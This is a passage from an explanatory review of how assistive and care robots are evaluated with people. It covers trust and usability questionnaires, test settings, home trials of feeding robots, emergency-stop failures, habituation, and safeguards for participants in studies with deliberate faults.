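Several competing questionnaires measure people's trust in robots. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) describes one of the best known, the Trust Perception Scale-HRI. Respondents answer 40 questions about what percentage of the time a robot will behave in a certain way. The studies that validated the scale used undergraduates and a simulation of a soldier working with a robot, so they provide weak support for using it with care home residents.

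Heron and Lau combined it with a second scale, which covers feelings during the interaction, such as unease at how the robot moved. They caution that both scales rely on people's recollections and may miss changes from moment to moment. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) partly solved this by using a 14-question version at five points in the experiment.

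A single total score can also hide the difference between trust and distrust. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most commonly used trust questionnaire in the context of AI and found that it measured the two separately. Researchers can write their own questions instead, as de Souza and colleagues found in about a quarter of the articles they reviewed. But *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) points out that researchers cannot check whether a single home-made question measures what they intended.

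The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which covers mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. A low score is a good result only if people also noticed the robot's faults, because ignoring a robot takes little effort. The System Usability Scale (SUS) combines ratings of ten statements into a score from 0 to 100. Six people used Nanavati and colleagues' feeding robot for a meal on a university campus, and their SUS scores ranged from 42.5 to 92.5. The lowest came from a man who could already feed himself with a custom 3D-printed fork holder, which may have influenced his score as much as the robot did.

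The scale that comes closest to measuring transparency is Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA), which produced the awareness scores in the Mirror Eyes experiment. Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans*, describe it as a measure of users' own experience. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), a nine-question version had a reliability of 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 is the maximum, so people answered the questions consistently, but their impressions could still be wrong. For example, someone who reads "Fetching lemon soda" while the arm goes for the melon soda may feel well informed.

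| Scale | What people rate | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | How often the robot will do well | Whether they would stop it when it doesn't |
| NASA-TLX | How demanding the task was | Whether it was easy because they ignored the robot |
| SUS | How easy the system is to use | Whether they could find the stop control in a hurry |
| SIPA | How well they feel they can follow the system | Whether they are right about what it is doing |

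### Videos, laboratories, hidden operators and homes

No single setting can answer every question about a design.

| Type of test | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Online video | Comparing messages with many people | Real stops, distraction and anything to lose |
| Laboratory | Measuring stop times under equal conditions | Clutter, routine and faults that nobody expects |
| Hidden operator | Trying out a behaviour before the software exists | The software's own delays and errors |
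| Home | Finding problems that nobody thought of | Large numbers and fair comparisons |

*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) reports a study in which 326 people watched videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic bottle into a bin. A person steered the arm to produce the failures, but the researchers didn't tell the viewers this. Videos like these ensure that everyone sees the same mistake, but the viewers couldn't stop the robot and had nothing of their own at risk.

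A hidden operator does the same for a live robot. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), participants believed a robot carrying toy bricks was autonomous, but an experimenter in the next room was controlling it. The researchers told them the truth at the end. This method is good for learning what people will say to a stuck robot but poor for measuring time to stop, because a human operator understands "Not that one!" far more reliably than speech recognition might.

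Some teams use a furnished test home as an intermediate step. *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments* describes demonstrating a robot in one so that participants could imagine living with it, but they observed the robot rather than relying on it.

Laboratory tests deliberately leave out much of ordinary life. Amal Nanavati explains in the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) that to test one part of a system, "you need to control all other aspects of the meal". Many projects never get past a demonstration. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot meant to help older adults in an emergency. The team demonstrated the robot's "stop" and "reset" commands but did not test them in logged trials, and the only person in the physical trials was a researcher.

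### Ten meals in one home

Few robots with arms have stayed in someone's home long enough to show how people's use of status information and controls changes over time. Nanavati and colleagues' feeding robot is one of them. Jonathan Ko, a co-author of the paper who has quadriplegia, used it at home for ten meals over five days, operating its app with a mouth joystick.

The app shows how long the robot has been planning and, once the arm moves, what percentage of the movement is complete. A lock icon means the robot won't move until the user presses a button. The user can pause the arm at any time and then resume, retry or go back. In the home study, Ko could also steer the arm himself.

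He soon combined these controls in ways the team hadn't planned. In some lighting, the robot had trouble detecting his face, and he didn't want it bringing a fork near his eyes by itself. Steering the fork to his mouth took many separate movements at first, so he changed the arm's resting position so that he could do it with one button press, which turned a single joint. When the robot had trouble picking up food, he sometimes let it move above the plate, paused it and did the rest himself. Being able to control the arm after pausing it made the pause button much more useful to him.

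Ko managed to eat while watching television, but not while working. He had hoped to ignore the robot, but he had to pay attention to it. He could listen to a programme while looking at the arm, but he couldn't read while looking at it or dictate text while chewing. This is the closest real evidence about the person doing paperwork, and it suggests that a status display competes with any work that involves reading.

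This evidence still comes from one man, Ko, who helped design the system. The researchers were also in the house, and Ko thought that if they hadn't been there, he would have got his work done and taken a bite every half hour. Nanavati and colleagues describe his strategies through examples and interviews rather than daily counts, so it isn't clear whether he checked the status less often by the end of the week.

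*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested another feeding robot at home over five days with two people, who ate three meals each. They could use a web app, physical buttons or head gestures, and the robot had status lights. Both participants, who were also co-authors of the paper, completed their meals with few interventions by the researchers and reported a low workload.

### When people can't use the stop control

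Nanavati and colleagues' emergency stop failed once during the campus meals. When the arm began a very large movement, a researcher pressed the button, but the press didn't register, so another researcher shut down the control software. At the next meal, Ko pressed the button during a similar movement and the arm stopped immediately. The team later replaced a worn adapter. Another participant pressed the button by mistake, and the researchers had to restart the software. *Lio* (2020) reports that a care robot also sometimes failed to detect presses of its emergency stop. Researchers should therefore test the button before every session and log every press.

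A working control can also be unavailable when the user needs it, or be triggered unintentionally. One campus participant used voice control, so he couldn't give commands while chewing or while other people were talking. His phone also mistook a number he mentioned in conversation for a command. Another man's phone kept opening full-screen pop-ups, two of which cancelled the robot's movement. In *WAFFLE* (2025), people accidentally stopped a feeding robot by opening their mouths in anticipation of a bite.

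Tests must include disabled people using their own devices, in the situations where they would need to stop the robot. With a feeding robot, for example, participants must try to stop it while their mouths are full. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends falling back on a large screen when speech fails, and recording how often the robot responds to speech that wasn't meant for it.

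A test of how users recover from problems needs a record of who solved each one. Over the six campus meals, users resolved 47 problems themselves and researchers stepped in 24 times. But the man with the pop-ups resolved 22 of those 47. The other five people resolved 25, and researchers stepped in 21 times for them, so a caregiver in the next room would have been called in often.

### Novelty and habituation

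A one-day test can make a design look better or worse than it will after longer use. In *Independence in the Home* (2023), a man with quadriplegia steered a robot around his home for a week, and his task time fell by 47% between the first day and the seventh.

Attention can also decline with repeated use. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot prompted people to stand up, and fewer did so immediately in the second session. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) found that methods for influencing people worked for a handful of interactions, then failed as people adapted. A light marking the can that the robot has chosen might lose its effect in the same way, especially if the robot nearly always chooses correctly.

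Only repeated tests with the same people can detect this, and such tests are rare. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most studies in public places look at single encounters or combine different users. An exception is *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), in which the same blind participants used a guide robot in three sessions over three weeks.

For the kitchen robot, researchers could introduce one or two harmless faults in weeks 1, 4 and 12. If people stop the robot in time less often but still correctly answer questions asked during pauses, they understand the signal but have stopped looking for it. A sound used only for risky errands might fix that, but a clearer icon wouldn't.

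### Keeping participants safe

A seeded fault has to look real without being able to hurt anyone. In the kitchen, the open can could hold a little water and the laptop could already be broken. The software should halt the arm just before the gripper closes, whether or not the participant reacts. Researchers can still check the log to see whether the participant tried to stop the arm in time.

*In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) describes sensible safeguards for a robot that puts food into people's mouths. The robot waited for a researcher to confirm before each main phase and stopped automatically if the contact force exceeded 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a full soda can. Both the researcher and the participant could reach an emergency stop.

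Deliberate faults can involve more contact than that. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), experimenters had a robot make errors on purpose while feeding and bathing people. In one error, the arm reached too far and pressed down on the participant's leg until the experimenters stopped it. Because of constraints at their living facility, the older participants took part only in the feeding trials, so the study can't show how they would have reacted to the bathing errors.

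Some faults don't belong in a user test. Nobody should disable or delay an emergency stop while a participant is within reach of the robot's arm, or make a robot that handles medication hand over the wrong pills to see whether someone notices.

Researchers should tell participants beforehand that the robot may make mistakes and that some may be deliberate, but not when they will happen. This will make participants somewhat more watchful, but informed consent justifies that. Nanavati and colleagues let any researcher step in if a participant asked or seemed distressed, or if the robot did something unexpected. Researchers should record runs that end this way separately, because nobody knows whether the participant would have stopped the robot in time. Afterwards, they should explain which faults they planned. Otherwise, someone who missed a fault may blame themselves, and someone who saw four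 may believe that the real robot is wrong almost half the time.
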